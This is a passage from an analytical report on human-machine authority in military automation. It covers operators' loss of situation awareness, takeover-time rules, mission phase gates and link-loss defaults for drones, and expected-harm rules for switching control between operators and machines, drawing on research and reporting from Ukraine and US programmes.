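Situation awareness is knowing what is around you, what it means and what will probably happen next. People lose some of it when they watch a machine do their work, and researchers call this being "out of the loop".

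In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, which then failed. People with low awareness took longer to decide once they were on their own. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness mainly to a shift from active to passive processing. An operator who has only read "neutral" on the screen will remember the label at best, whereas one who has worked out for herself that the track is an airliner will remember its route and steady climb.

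The problem can arise without any transfer of control. Parasuraman and colleagues describe an experiment by Rovira and others in which participants picked the most dangerous enemy unit in a simulated battle and a friendly unit to engage it. Some automated aids listed possible pairings with facts such as distances and left the judgement to the participant. Others recommended pairings, as a ranked list, the top three options or a single best choice.

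When the recommendations were right, participants decided faster and more accurately. When they were wrong, accuracy fell drastically with all three kinds of recommendation, but not when the aid gave only facts. Accuracy fell further when the aid was right 80 percent of the time than when it was right 60 percent, presumably because people check a more reliable aid less. Participants made every decision themselves, so an operator at the advice tier can also end up out of the loop.

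The most reliable machines are the hardest to take over from, because the longer a machine has been right, the less the operator will have looked at the evidence behind its answers. She is also likely to get control back just when the machine meets a track it can't handle. Patriot crews, who watched a mostly automatic system for long periods, had this problem in 2003.

In the experiment on supervising several vehicles, however, awareness rose with automation. The two findings are compatible because the software took over identifying targets, which freed people to watch the map, and the experiment tested how well they watched it. It compared the periods before and after the software came on, so nobody had to take target identification back. The frigate's operator may likewise know much more about four fast tracks, and much less about the airliners, when the machine handles the airliners. Whether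 that is worthwhile depends on how likely she is to have to take the airliners back quickly.

Designers can have automation return some work to operators before their awareness fades. The MINIMA Project's *Evaluation Results* covers trials in November 2017 with a highly automated system for managing arriving aircraft. The system measured air traffic controllers' brain activity, among other signals, and assigned them tasks according to their state to keep their performance up. Giving controllers some aircraft to manage after ten minutes without a decision is simpler, but elapsed time doesn't show whether an operator is attentive or bored.

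If the system returns a track to the operator with only a label, she has to reconstruct the reasons for the label or trust it. She could take over much faster with a short history showing the track's height over the last five minutes, its replies to radio challenges, and the evidence that made the classification uncertain.

### Extra load after a switch

Transferring control also takes effort. Rowan (2023) ran three experiments with 40 participants each for a dissertation at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*. Participants did several tasks at once in a computer simulation, and one of the tasks could switch between manual and automatic control. Their workload stayed higher for some time after a switch. Rowan argues that designers should account for this residual load in their operator models and in the system's design.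 He also lists difficulty telling which mode is active among the unintended consequences of adaptive automation.

Moving work to the machine does not always reduce the operator's load at once, although the models of task demand used for triggers usually assume it does. Suppose, as an invented example, that the machine takes over tracks that occupy the operator for 15 seconds of every minute. She spends 10 seconds working out which tracks have gone and another 20 seconds catching up when they come back. The two transfers take her 30 seconds, so she saves time only if the machine keeps the tracks for more than two minutes.

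| Time with the machine | Work saved | Cost of both transfers | Net effect on the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 7.5 s | 30 s | 22.5 s more work |
| 2 minutes | 30 s | 30 s | None |
| 5 minutes | 75 s | 30 s | 45 s less work |
| 10 minutes | 150 s | 30 s | 120 s less work |

A total over ten minutes doesn't show when the operator loses time. She loses the first 10 seconds just after the trigger fires, when she is busiest, and a missile at 300 m/s covers 3 km in that time. If the machine took tracks she had not yet looked at, she would have nothing to forget and little to work out. The message "12 airliners to automatic" would also take less time to understand than 12 labels that change colour one after another.

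Designers can use the break-even time from this calculation as a minimum stay. Tracks that pass to the machine because of overload should remain there at least that long, unless the machine can't handle them. The minimum stay works alongside hysteresis, the gap between the thresholds for raising and lowering the tier. It doesn't apply when the machine takes a single track that has reached a critical range. The purpose of that takeover is to save the ship, even if it adds to the operator's work.

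When load falls and nothing is urgent, the system can return tracks gradually. The machine in the Dutch design works on every track continuously, so it could remain in charge of each returned track until the operator has entered her own identification. This would keep the operator and the machine from each leaving a track to the other. Returning three or four tracks at a time would also show whether she is ready for more.

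### Takeover time and the warning rule

When control returns from the machine to the operator in an emergency, there is no time for this. The time she needs to resume the task competently is called the takeover time, and the warning has to come early enough to allow for it.

Much of the research on takeover time concerns drivers of automated cars. Americans for Responsible Innovation based its proposed five-second delay on studies in which drivers' understanding of the road kept improving for several seconds after they had grasped the minimum. The general pattern probably holds for weapons operators too. People can act before they understand the situation, so an operator who presses "acknowledge" after two seconds has shown that she noticed the alert, but not that she has taken over competently.

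Drivers' takeover times don't carry over to an officer facing a possible missile. The officer can't take in a track's history at a glance, the way a driver takes in the road. A driver who is unsure can usually brake, but the officer has no equivalent option, since firing may kill the people in an aircraft and waiting may lose the ship. A launch is also final unless the crew can abort the interceptor in flight, whereas a driver can correct bad steering a moment later. Finally, most drivers return to a task they have done for years, while an officer may have made very few real decisions to fire, or none.

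The numbers for a weapon system therefore have to come from its own operators, tested after a realistic period of leaving the work to the machine. They fit into a simple rule:

warning time ≥ alert time + orientation time + decision time

Alert time is how long the operator takes to notice the warning and turn to the right track. Orientation time is how long she takes to rebuild her picture of the situation, and it should grow with the time she has been away and the number of tracks she gets back. Decision time is how long she would need to decide if she had been following the track all along. As with the time budget, designers should use high percentiles of these times. To measure orientation time, testers would have to stop the simulation at different moments after the warning and ask her what she knows, because timing a key press can't measure it.

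An operator's warning time ends at the last moment when a decision can still take effect. On a frigate, that moment comes before impact because processing and the interceptor's flight take time.

The rule also assumes that the system can detect when a person should take over. It can warn the operator that a track fits none of its categories, that a sensor has failed, or that the track is about to enter an area where only a person may decide. It gives no warning when it misclassifies a track with high confidence, as happened with the Tornado. The handover then starts only when somebody suspects an error, and people who trust the system are slow to do so.

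### When the margin is too short

Suppose the machine on the frigate has been identifying all tracks for twenty minutes. A new one appears at 27 km, heading for the ship at 300 m/s. The machine has not identified it after 20 seconds and passes it to the operator. The track is now at 21 km. Processing and the interceptor's flight take 25 seconds, as before, so she has 35 seconds to decide before the track reaches 10.5 km.

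An operator who has kept up with the picture needs 25 seconds for such a track, say 5 to notice it and 20 to decide. If this operator needs another 20 seconds for orientation because she has been away, her takeover takes 45 seconds, and she will be 10 seconds late. (These times are again illustrative.)

The best remedy is an earlier warning. To give her 45 seconds, the machine would have to alert her when the track is at 24 km, only 10 seconds after it appears. Designers could have the machine alert her if it hasn't identified a track within 10 seconds, then keep working on the track while she catches up. She would get some needless alerts about tracks the machine could have identified in 12 or 15 seconds, and too many of those would make her less attentive.

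Even an immediate warning won't always be enough. When two missiles appear together, the operator has 55 seconds from first detection to deal with both. If she has been following the situation, she needs 50 seconds. After twenty minutes away from it, she would need 70, so she could deal with only one. If the ship's designers calculated how many tracks she can handle from tests with alert, active operators, their figure will be too high after a quiet watch.

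If the warning has already come too late, a partial return or a second operator may still get a person's decision in time.

| Who takes the track | Alert | Orientation | Decision | Total | Compared with 35 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator takes back all tracks | 5 s | 20 s | 20 s | 45 s | 10 s too long |
| Operator takes back this track only | 5 s | 8 s | 20 s | 33 s | 2 s to spare |
| Second operator who has followed the track | 5 s | 0 s | 20 s | 25 s | 10 s to spare |

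In a partial return, the machine keeps handling the other tracks and gives the operator only the doubtful one, or only one question about it, such as whether its route matches a scheduled flight. This shortens her orientation time to 8 seconds in the example. But she sees little of what surrounds the track, so she may not notice that three others are approaching in the same formation, which would be strong evidence about all four. A partial return also leaves only 2 seconds to spare, so it fails if she is slightly slower than expected.

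A second operator saves the time needed to get oriented only if he has already been working on the tracks. An operator who has only watched the same automatic system for twenty minutes is also out of the loop. The ship could keep one person identifying some of the tracks by hand at all times, which would also preserve skill, but navies introduce these systems partly to reduce crews. The second operator also needs the authority to decide, or he will lose the seconds he saved by having to ask for permission.

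If neither of them can decide by the deadline, the system takes a preset action, its safe default. Auto GCAS has a good default. It can return the controls to a pilot who may still be unconscious because it keeps checking the terrain and can pull up again. The frigate's default is harder to choose because holding fire exposes the ship, while firing could bring down an airliner. Before the deadline, the crew can take reversible steps that are reasonable whether or not the track is an airliner, such as turning the ship, calling the track on the radio or pointing a launcher without firing. These may reduce the danger, but someone still has to decide whether to shoot when the track reaches 10.5 km. The operator has no time to work that out during the attack, so her commander has to choose the default beforehand, taking into account what else is likely to be flying in the area.

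## Mission phase gates: permissions fixed in advance

The frigate's commander must choose what the ship does if nobody decides by the deadline before knowing which track that choice will apply to. A phase gate extends this kind of advance choice to a whole mission. Before the ship sails or the aircraft takes off, someone decides how much the machine may do by itself in each phase, area or period. That limit holds even if the operator is later overloaded or a target is about to escape.

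### The parts of a gate

A complete gate specifies:

- the task it covers, such as identifying tracks or releasing a weapon
- the highest tier that the machine may use for that task
- the entry conditions, which must be true before the permission takes effect
- the area and the period in which it applies
- the expiry, which ends a permission or an approval already given
- who can revoke it, and how their order reaches the machine.

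On the frigate, a gate might let the machine identify tracks at the veto tier between 06:00 and 10:00, as long as the ship is in open water and its IFF system works. If the IFF system fails at 08:00, identification drops back to the approval tier. The period of authority is separate from the expiry of each approval. An officer may have authority to approve attacks all morning, but each approval she gives lapses after two minutes.

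Tempo and load triggers respond to what is happening now, whereas a gate depends on the plan. The crew can learn a gate beforehand, and the people who write it have time to consult intelligence staff and lawyers, but they write it without knowing what the crew will face.

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated the opposite approach, in which an AI system's authority changes continuously. Their imaginary team is planning a cyberattack on an air defence network, and each quantity has a value between 0 and 1:

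rate of change of authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

At the start of the simulated hour, trust is 0.40, shared awareness 0.25 and uncertainty 0.35, so authority rises at a rate of 0.18. Maathuis and Cools describe the uncertainty as elevated, but it only cancels out the shared awareness, so trust still drives authority up. Later, trust collapses and authority falls abruptly with it. A gate could have set authority too high or too low, but the team would have known the level and when it would change.

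The area can be the most important part of a gate. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose and struck its own target but relied on a map drawn by a person. How much such a map restricts the drone depends on what else is inside the line. If the only vehicles there belong to the enemy, the person who drew the line has done most of the target selection, whereas the machine does most of it if the area includes a village.

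The Cipher Brief recommends that planners write a short statement for each type of mission, explaining what role people play in the decision, why, and the trade-offs in speed, survivability and risk of escalation. That is a good start, but one statement per mission type is too coarse for an uncrewed aircraft, which may need no help flying to an area but a great deal of help deciding what to attack there.

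### One mission from launch to return

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft with one missile has to find and destroy a mobile missile launcher somewhere in a square 10 km across. The square is 60 km from the airfield, a flight of 25 minutes at 40 m/s. The gates below are invented, and other sets would also be reasonable.

| Phase | Highest tier | Condition for the next phase | Default if the condition fails |
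|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Approval for take-off | Navigation, radio link and weapon lock all work | Stay on the ground |
| Transit | Full machine control for flying; weapon locked | Two independent methods place the aircraft inside the square | Return |
| Search | Full machine control for flying and sensors; weapon locked | An object looks like a launcher | Search until only the fuel for the return is left, then return |
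| Identification | Approval for the label "launcher"; weapon locked | A person agrees with the label and sees no civilians nearby | Resume the search |
| Engagement | Approval for the attack; full machine control for guidance afterwards | A person approves and the missile leaves the aircraft | Lock the weapon and identify the object again |
| Return | Full machine control for flying; weapon locked | The aircraft lands | Land in an empty area chosen beforehand |

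The aircraft flies itself for almost the whole mission, but it can never start an attack. It can carry out every default action without asking anyone. A default such as "request instructions" would fail when the aircraft cannot reach an operator, which is when it most needs a default.

Existing systems divide the work in roughly this way. Focus' *Тотальная война дронов* reports that the latest version of Linza, a Ukrainian reconnaissance drone, can fly to an area and back with almost a single press of a button, while the operator still makes the final choice of target. For the search phase, FFI's *The Army has received its first swarm drones* describes a Norwegian swarm that an operator can send to find all enemy targets in an area. The operator then decides what should happen, and the software works out how to do it.

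### When the radio link drops

The link matters most at the identification and engagement gates, where the aircraft has to wait for a person. If the link drops, nobody can approve an attack, call one off or revoke the permission. The aircraft also can't detect whether the cause was a jammer, a hill or a shell hitting the control post, or whether the operator was trying to cancel the attack.

Returning is the most cautious choice if the aircraft can find its way. It keeps the weapon away from a situation that nobody is watching, and flying away from a jammer may restore the link. But a jammer then protects the enemy as well as a missile battery would, because it sends every aircraft home. Many attack drones are also built for one-way flights, and a crew may not want one coming back with a live warhead.

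Loitering makes sense when the interruption is likely to be short. If the aircraft has fuel for 40 minutes and needs 25 to get home, it can circle for 10 and keep five in reserve. But while it circles, it is an easy target, and the launcher may leave.

If the aircraft continues without weapons, it can keep photographing the area and deliver the pictures once the link returns. This preserves much of the value of a reconnaissance flight but almost none of the value of an attack drone. Continuing also means flying longer without an operator. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone sent 200 km by itself could suffer a system error on the way and endanger friendly forces or civilians. He considers it more realistic for an operator to guide the drone to the target's area before it starts searching on its own.

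The case for letting a drone complete an attack after it loses its link is strongest when a person approved the attack seconds earlier and the drone still has the same target in view. Suppose, for illustration, that the link drops after approval in 100 attacks, and the operator would have called off five of them. If all the drones continue, five hit something the operator would have spared. If they all break off, the force loses 95 attacks the operator still wanted. A commander might accept the five unwanted strikes when the target is a launcher about to fire at a city, but not when it is a lorry parked beside a market.

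"Already approved" can also be interpreted broadly. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones close to Russian air bases in lorries and says it hit 41 aircraft. According to Ukraine's account, relayed by Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, some drones lost their signal, continued along a planned route using AI, and armed their warheads automatically when they detected their targets. People had chosen the bases and presumably the types of aircraft. It isn't clear whether a person had also chosen the individual aircraft that those drones struck. This may matter little on a military airfield, but it would matter a great deal on a road with both army lorries and buses.

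A sensible default would therefore depend on the phase. During transit and search, the aircraft could loiter for a few minutes and then return. During identification, it should keep its weapon locked. After approval, it could finish the attack if it has tracked the same target continuously and the approval hasn't expired. An onboard clock can enforce the expiry without a radio, and expiry is the only way to withdraw permission from an aircraft that nobody can reach. Neither Ukraine nor the US Air Force seems to have published its aircraft's full set of defaults.

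### The last stretch in Ukraine

Ukrainian forces have more experience than most with completing an approved attack after losing the link to the drone, because jamming often cuts it just before impact. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* relays an interview with Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment. The operator identifies the target by eye and marks it in the camera picture, and software on the drone keeps it in view and steers towards it. If jamming then cuts the video or the command link, the drone continues. The link can also break without enemy action. For example, the Hornet, a drone that communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, can lose its satellites in a steep dive.

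According to Trench Art, this guidance spread to short-range drones in 2025 and to medium-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. Euromaidan Press (2026), citing a ministry account, reports a similar handover in long-range strike drones. They navigate by comparing roads, rivers and terrain with stored satellite images, then switch from manual guidance to autonomous control for the final approach. RSIS (2026) argues that drones that no longer need a link are immune to jamming, and that Russia's electronic warfare had not caught up by mid-year.

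CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, reports that autonomous navigation, including on the final approach, raised the share of drones that hit from about 10 to 20 percent to about 70 to 80 percent. A target that used to take eight or nine drones often took one or two. These figures are roughly consistent, since a 15 percent hit rate means almost seven attempts per hit on average, and a 75 percent rate means 1.3. But they come from interviews with officials and manufacturers, not from a controlled comparison, and a strike within a "reasonable radius" could count as a hit. They also don't measure whether the drones hit the right target.

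The distance at which the machine takes over determines how long the operator's approval must stay valid. The flight times below assume a drone flying at 25 m/s, and the last column shows how far a pedestrian walks in that time at 1.5 m/s.

| Distance to the target | Where the figure comes from | Flight time | Pedestrian walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | Earlier target recognition, in CSIS | 12 s | 18 m |
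| 500 m | Minimum in a 2026 ministry trial | 20 s | 30 m |
| 1 km | Average in combat, in CSIS | 40 s | 60 m |
| 2 km | Best conditions, in CSIS | 80 s | 120 m |
| 3 km | Upper limit of one guidance kit, in CSIS | 120 s | 180 m |

In practice the link often lasts for part of that flight, so the operator can still watch. But some pilots hand over control early. One with the call sign Mex told Reuters that he can set a point 2 to 3 km from a target and the drone adjusts to it, according to UNIAN's *Має банк памʼяті*. He had recently struck a target about 20 km away, which he said would have been impossible without the guidance. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* describes that target as "what appeared to be a Russian tank", so the approval can be uncertain before the machine takes over.

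The trial in the table was Ukraine's first test of this technology with one scenario and clear criteria, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven companies passed by hitting the vehicle in two of three attempts.

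Three attempts are weak evidence about any one product. A drone that hits half the time would pass this test half the time, and one that hits 80 percent of the time would still fail about one test in ten. The overall result is better evidence, because if all seven products hit only half the time, there would be about a 6 percent chance that six or more passed. The ministry doesn't mention jamming, decoys or civilian vehicles in the scenario, so the trial seems to have tested the guidance but not the choice of target.

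The ministry also says that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of 2026, but it does not give the starting number. It says a person still decides on each strike. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* reports that units decide whether to use the guidance on a particular mission, so people close to the fighting control the permission for this phase.

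Charter97's *Украинские дроны с искусственным интеллектом охотятся на врага* (2025) reports that algorithms have mistaken puddles for vehicles and trees for targets, and that reflections and forest often mislead them. CSIS reports that decoys, fog, snow and darkness also mislead them. A pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade told Euromaidan Press that the technology he had tested was "still raw" and handled vehicles on uneven ground badly. None of these sources gives an error rate. If a drone switches to the wrong target, an operator can correct it only while the link works.

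The operator's part in choosing the target may be shrinking too. A soldier quoted in Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (2026) praises AI that spots a target from a kilometre away and puts a frame around it when the operator may not see it at all. An operator who approves a target he can't make out is relying on the machine's identification.

Ukraine allows weapons more autonomy against targets that carry no people. The Cipher Brief reports that the Octopus interceptor is designed to destroy Russian drones in flight without a person approving each interception. Small Wars Journal describes Ukrainian rules as still prohibiting fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. A gate that specifies the type of target can permit these interceptions while that prohibition stays in place, but only if the interceptor can reliably tell a drone from a small crewed aircraft.

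### Weapon release on uncrewed wingmen

The US Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters, and leaves the decision to fire to a person. In July 2026, one of them, Anduril's YFQ-44A, launched an air-to-air missile for the first time. Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) reports that the AIM-120 was inert and the target existed only as data, beyond the aircraft's line of sight.

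The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes a staged approach to the launch. The aircraft first carried inert missiles so that engineers could check its handling. Testers then connected the aircraft and the weapon by data link and confirmed in simulation that the aircraft executed an operator's commands precisely. They released a missile only after completing these steps. This order is sensible because a gate that depends on a person's command also depends on the equipment that carries it.

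The Air Force states that these aircraft will not use weapons autonomously and that only a human operator can authorise weapon release. After authorisation, the aircraft carries out the engagement itself within limits the operator has set, as Air Data News explains. Weapon release is therefore at the approval tier, and the manoeuvres that follow are under full machine control. Ukraine's drones divide the work similarly, but their operators usually mark a target they can see on video, whereas a fighter pilot may have to judge a distant aircraft from radar data.

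The test showed that a command could lead to a launch, but it can't provide a hit rate because there was no target. The Air Force has not said publicly how the aircraft behaves if the link fails between authorisation and release. Suppose the aircraft needs 30 seconds to reach a firing position and loses contact after 10. It could fire because a person has approved the launch, or hold because that person can no longer object. Both are compatible with the principle that a person decides on release. Holding seems the better default unless the approval explicitly covers those 30 seconds, because the missile is still on the aircraft and the force can try again.

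If a pilot has to approve shots for two uncrewed jets while flying a fighter, the gate can't ensure that she has time to check either target.

### How gates fail

The simplest failure is a visible change at the target after approval, such as a bus stopping beside the launcher or the launcher's crew coming out with their hands up. The drone can compare the latest picture with the one the operator approved, and break off if something new appears within a set distance. Suppose the scene changes in five of 100 attacks, and the software detects 80 percent of the changes but raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the other cases. It would prevent four of the five wrong strikes, but also stop nine or ten that should have gone ahead. Attack drones can cost as little as $400, according to The Cipher Brief, so the wasted hardware is a minor expense, but letting a launcher escape may be serious. An enemy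 who learns how the check works can also trigger it with smoke or a decoy.

Other changes don't show up on camera. An approval may rest on intelligence that a building is a headquarters, but the staff may have moved out yesterday. Setting an expiry based on how quickly the facts go out of date can limit this risk. If there is a 2 percent chance each minute that the reason for an attack disappears, about 98 percent of approvals are still sound after one minute and 94 percent after three. To keep the figure above 95 percent, approvals would have to lapse after two and a half minutes. For a warehouse with a 0.1 percent chance per hour, the same standard allows about two days. Shorter expiries require more renewals, each of which needs a working link and some of the operator's attention. If the aircraft takes four minutes to get into position, a two-and-a-half-minute approval will lapse on the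 way, and a jammer can prevent its renewal.

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) suggests further safeguards for military AI. The system would trace every command to an authenticated source, continuously check that its actions still match the authorised objective, and refer any deviation to a person. The design is untested, and it only advises people, leaving weapons under direct human control. Its checks would also miss many outdated approvals because they detect departures from orders, and a drone flying accurately towards the former headquarters is still following its orders.

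Phases can also overlap. Suppose the aircraft passes a second launcher while returning with its missile unused. The return gate locks the weapon, while the search gate would let the aircraft propose a new target. If the software applies whichever gate it entered last, the result depends on how the code happens to be written. Applying the stricter gate until a person reopens the search is safer, but the launcher may be gone by then. A gate can also conflict with a tempo trigger, and that conflict needs its own rule. People can open a gate by accident, as the Patriot director did in 2003 when an order he meant as preparation allowed a launcher to fire.

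Finally, the machine may be wrong about which phase it is in. Jamming and false satellite signals can make an aircraft's navigation system show that it has reached the search area when it is still over a friendly unit. Planners can allow for this by opening the gate only when the aircraft's estimated position is well inside the boundary. Suppose it navigates without satellites and its error grows by 1 percent of the distance flown. After 60 km it could be 600 metres off, so the gate should stay closed in the outer 600 metres of the 10 km square. That leaves 77 percent of the area open, but the same margin would leave only 36 percent of a square 3 km across.

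Comparing the ground with stored images can reduce the error, but may fail over snow or featureless fields. Requiring two methods to agree before the weapon unlocks makes a mistake less likely, as long as they don't both depend on satellites. The weapon stays locked when they disagree, so an enemy who can disrupt either method can stop the attack without shooting the aircraft down.

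## Combining the triggers into one switching rule

The frigate may have a phase gate, a tempo trigger and several estimates of the operator's load running at once, and these will sometimes conflict. The operator may be overloaded, which is a reason to give the machine more work, when the phase gate doesn't allow it. The ship's designers have to decide in advance which trigger takes priority.

### The order of decision

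A sensible rule works in this order:

1. The phase gate caps the tier for the task.
2. The tempo and load triggers propose a change within that cap.
3. A comparison of expected harm decides whether the change would help.

A trigger does not mean that the rules permit a change of control or that the machine would do better than the operator. The gate therefore checks permission before the trigger, and the comparison checks performance after it. The triggers are still needed because the comparison alone would move work to the machine whenever the machine was slightly better, even in quiet periods when the operator needs the practice.

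Suppose again that the frigate's orders let the machine identify tracks on its own but not fire without approval. The operator is now busy 82 percent of the time, so the load trigger would have the machine identify the twelve airliners. The tempo trigger would have it also identify one of the four fast tracks and fire, but the gate limits it to identifying the track and preparing a shot. The comparison then uses results from earlier tests. The machine takes the airliners if it identifies them about as well as the operator does, but she keeps the fast track if it often mistakes small jets for missiles.

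Le Blanc and Oxstrand also recommend critical-event triggers for emergencies that leave a person no time to respond, and note that designers can use them alongside other triggers. They cite a study by Moray, Inagaki and Itoh in which critical-event triggers improved performance during severe accidents.

*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) specifies a similar rule for a controller's digital assistant. The cap on the assistant's help depends on the task's purpose. The assistant may help with a speed change that smooths the flow of traffic, but never with one that keeps two aircraft apart. It may not take over any task involving a flight in a suspected conflict, however busy the controller is. The paper is a design specification and doesn't measure how well the rule performs.

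Rules that combine several triggers quickly become too complicated for anyone to predict. The assistant rates traffic, task load and the controller's mental state as low, medium or high, both now and in the near future, which gives 729 combinations. Veyrié and colleagues reduce these to a decision tree at most four questions deep, so that designers can inspect it and the display can show the controller a short reason for each change.

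### Comparing the expected harm

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, provide a simple test of whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It needs the rates at which each of them misses real failures and raises false alarms, the costs of those mistakes, and how common failures are. The same arithmetic works for tracks:

expected harm per track = hostile share × miss rate × cost of a miss + harmless share × wrongful engagement rate × cost of a wrongful engagement

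The rates in this example are illustrative. Under time pressure, the operator misses 20 percent of threats and wrongly engages 1 percent of harmless tracks. The machine misses 2 percent and wrongly engages 3 percent. If 100 of 1,000 tracks are hostile, the operator misses 20 and wrongly engages 9, while the machine misses 2 and wrongly engages 27, so each makes 29 mistakes. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the machine does better only when more than 10 percent of tracks are hostile.

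If a wrongful engagement counts ten times as heavily as a miss, the break-even point rises to 53 percent. The break-even point also depends on how much time the operator has, because time pressure mainly increases her misses.

| Operator's situation | Misses | Wrongful engagements | Break-even, equal costs | Break-even, wrongful engagement × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time | 5% | 1% | 40% | 87% |
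| Time pressure | 20% | 1% | 10% | 53% |
| No time, so the ship holds fire | 100% | 0% | 3% | 23% |

The last row matters most for a tempo trigger. Even when the operator can't decide at all, holding fire does less harm than letting the machine fire if wrongful engagements weigh ten times as much and fewer than 23 percent of tracks are hostile. Lack of time for a human decision is therefore not enough to justify a machine decision.

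The hostile share depends on which tracks the designers count. If one of the frigate's sixteen tracks is a missile, the share is 6 percent, and the operator should keep the whole picture if all errors are weighted equally. But if the missile must be one of the four fast tracks, the share among those four is 25 percent, and the machine should take them. This is a good reason to define a transfer narrowly, by speed, height and heading, as the doctrine statements on Aegis ships do.

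A veto also changes the result if the operator has time to use it. Suppose she stops half of the machine's wrongful engagements but also a few correct ones, raising the miss rate from 2 to 3 percent. The break-even point under time pressure then falls from 10 to about 3 percent with equal weights, and from 53 to 23 percent with the heavier weight.

The weights are the weakest part of the calculation, because no test can measure them. A commander can at least set different weights for open ocean and for a strait with heavy airliner traffic. The error rates also have to come from conditions similar to those in which the rule will be used. For instance, rates measured with a working IFF system would be misleading once that system failed.

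### Authority close to a deadline

Expected harm changes as a deadline approaches. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, analyses this for a pilot who gets an engine-failure alert during take-off. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, but above that speed it may no longer be able to stop on the runway, so the pilot should take off and make an emergency landing. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, identify the problem, decide, and begin to brake.

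Inagaki's model allows for false alerts and for pilots who misread the situation or hesitate. Wrong and late decisions both cause losses, which vary with the circumstances. He calculates the expected loss once an alert has sounded, both if the pilot decides and if the computer does. Far below V1, the pilot should have authority. Very close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate. In between, the better choice depends on the situation. Inagaki concludes that authority should pass between human and machine as circumstances change, rather than stay permanently with either.

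The model also shows that the pilot could keep authority throughout only if the display showed "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure". An "Engine failure" message means "stop" at one moment and "continue" a second later. In experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, however, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority passed back and forth.

A similar calculation for the frigate gives a switching point in seconds. Suppose a track has a 30 percent chance of being hostile, and the operator needs 15 seconds on average to decide and 25 at the 95th percentile. If she decides in time, she misses 5 percent of threats and wrongly engages 1 percent of harmless tracks. If she is late, the ship holds fire. The machine still misses 2 percent of threats and wrongly engages 3 percent of harmless tracks. If both errors count equally, the machine should have authority whenever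 she starts with less than about 29 seconds. If wrongful engagements count ten times as much, the threshold falls to about 13 seconds. With that heavier weighting and only a 20 percent chance that the track is hostile, the machine should not fire at it, however little time remains.

The pilot's problem is easier than the frigate crew's in one respect. The flight crew calculates V1 before take-off, and nobody is trying to deceive them about it. The frigate crew's deadline depends on a classification that can be wrong, as it was for the Tornado.

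The machine can also warn the operator and leave the decision to her. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compare the two for a driver who hasn't braked behind a slowing car. A warning works only if the machine recognises the danger, notices that the driver isn't braking, and gets a response in time. Automatic braking doesn't need the response. With invented rates of 95, 98 and 80 percent, the warning prevents 74 percent of collisions and automatic braking 93 percent. (The calculation assumes that the machine's two checks fail independently.)

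False readings would cause needless braking as often as needless warnings, but needless braking can cause a rear-end collision. Waiting for more data makes false readings rarer but leaves the driver less time to respond to a warning. Action by the machine therefore suits a late trigger better than an early one, which leaves time for a warning.

People also accept some interventions more readily than others. Inagaki and Sheridan report simulator experiments in which drivers were more willing to accept a machine that braked when they had failed to than one that blocked a lane change they wanted, even though blocking prevented more accidents than a warning did. If the steering wheel only stiffens, the driver can still override it. The equivalent on a warship would be to ask for a second confirmation before firing at a climbing aircraft with a civilian code. On the Vincennes, that might have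 alerted the captain to the mistake without taking the decision from him.

### The cost of switching and the chance of an override

These comparisons leave out the burden of the transfer itself. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) include it in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*. In their model, only the person or the machine controls the system at each step. The model's objective has three parts: how the system performs under whoever is in control, a switching penalty for the person, and a switching penalty for the machine. The person's penalty represents burdens such as the effort of shifting attention.

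The model also includes the operator's tendency to override, written p. This is the probability that she actually takes control when she should and the machine hasn't asked her to. An override is worth attempting only if

saving from human control × p > switching cost for the person

If that switching cost is 0.3 and p is 0.6, human control must promise to save at least 0.5. If the operator is tired and p falls to 0.3, it must promise at least 1.0. When both sides agree to a handover, the transfer is certain, but the machine's switching cost comes on top. Banik and Hovakimyan prove that an override without such agreement can be the cheapest option only if p is at least

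switching cost for the person ÷ (switching cost for the person + switching cost for the machine)

With switching costs of 0.3 and 0.2, that minimum is 0.6. Below it, the suggested response is to alert the operator or make it easier for her to take over.

Their switching rule applies to linear systems with quadratic costs, in which each new state is a weighted sum of the last state and the control inputs, and costs grow with the square of the error. It assumes that the person and the machine share one goal, that each follows a fixed control formula, and that p and all the costs are already known. One of its conditions seems wrong when p is low. With p at 0.3 and the same switching costs, the condition for an agreed handover to the person is met once the handover would save about 0.29. But the handover costs 0.5, so one that saved 0.4 would meet the condition and still leave the team 0.1 worse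 off. Comparing the costs of the options directly avoids this mistake.

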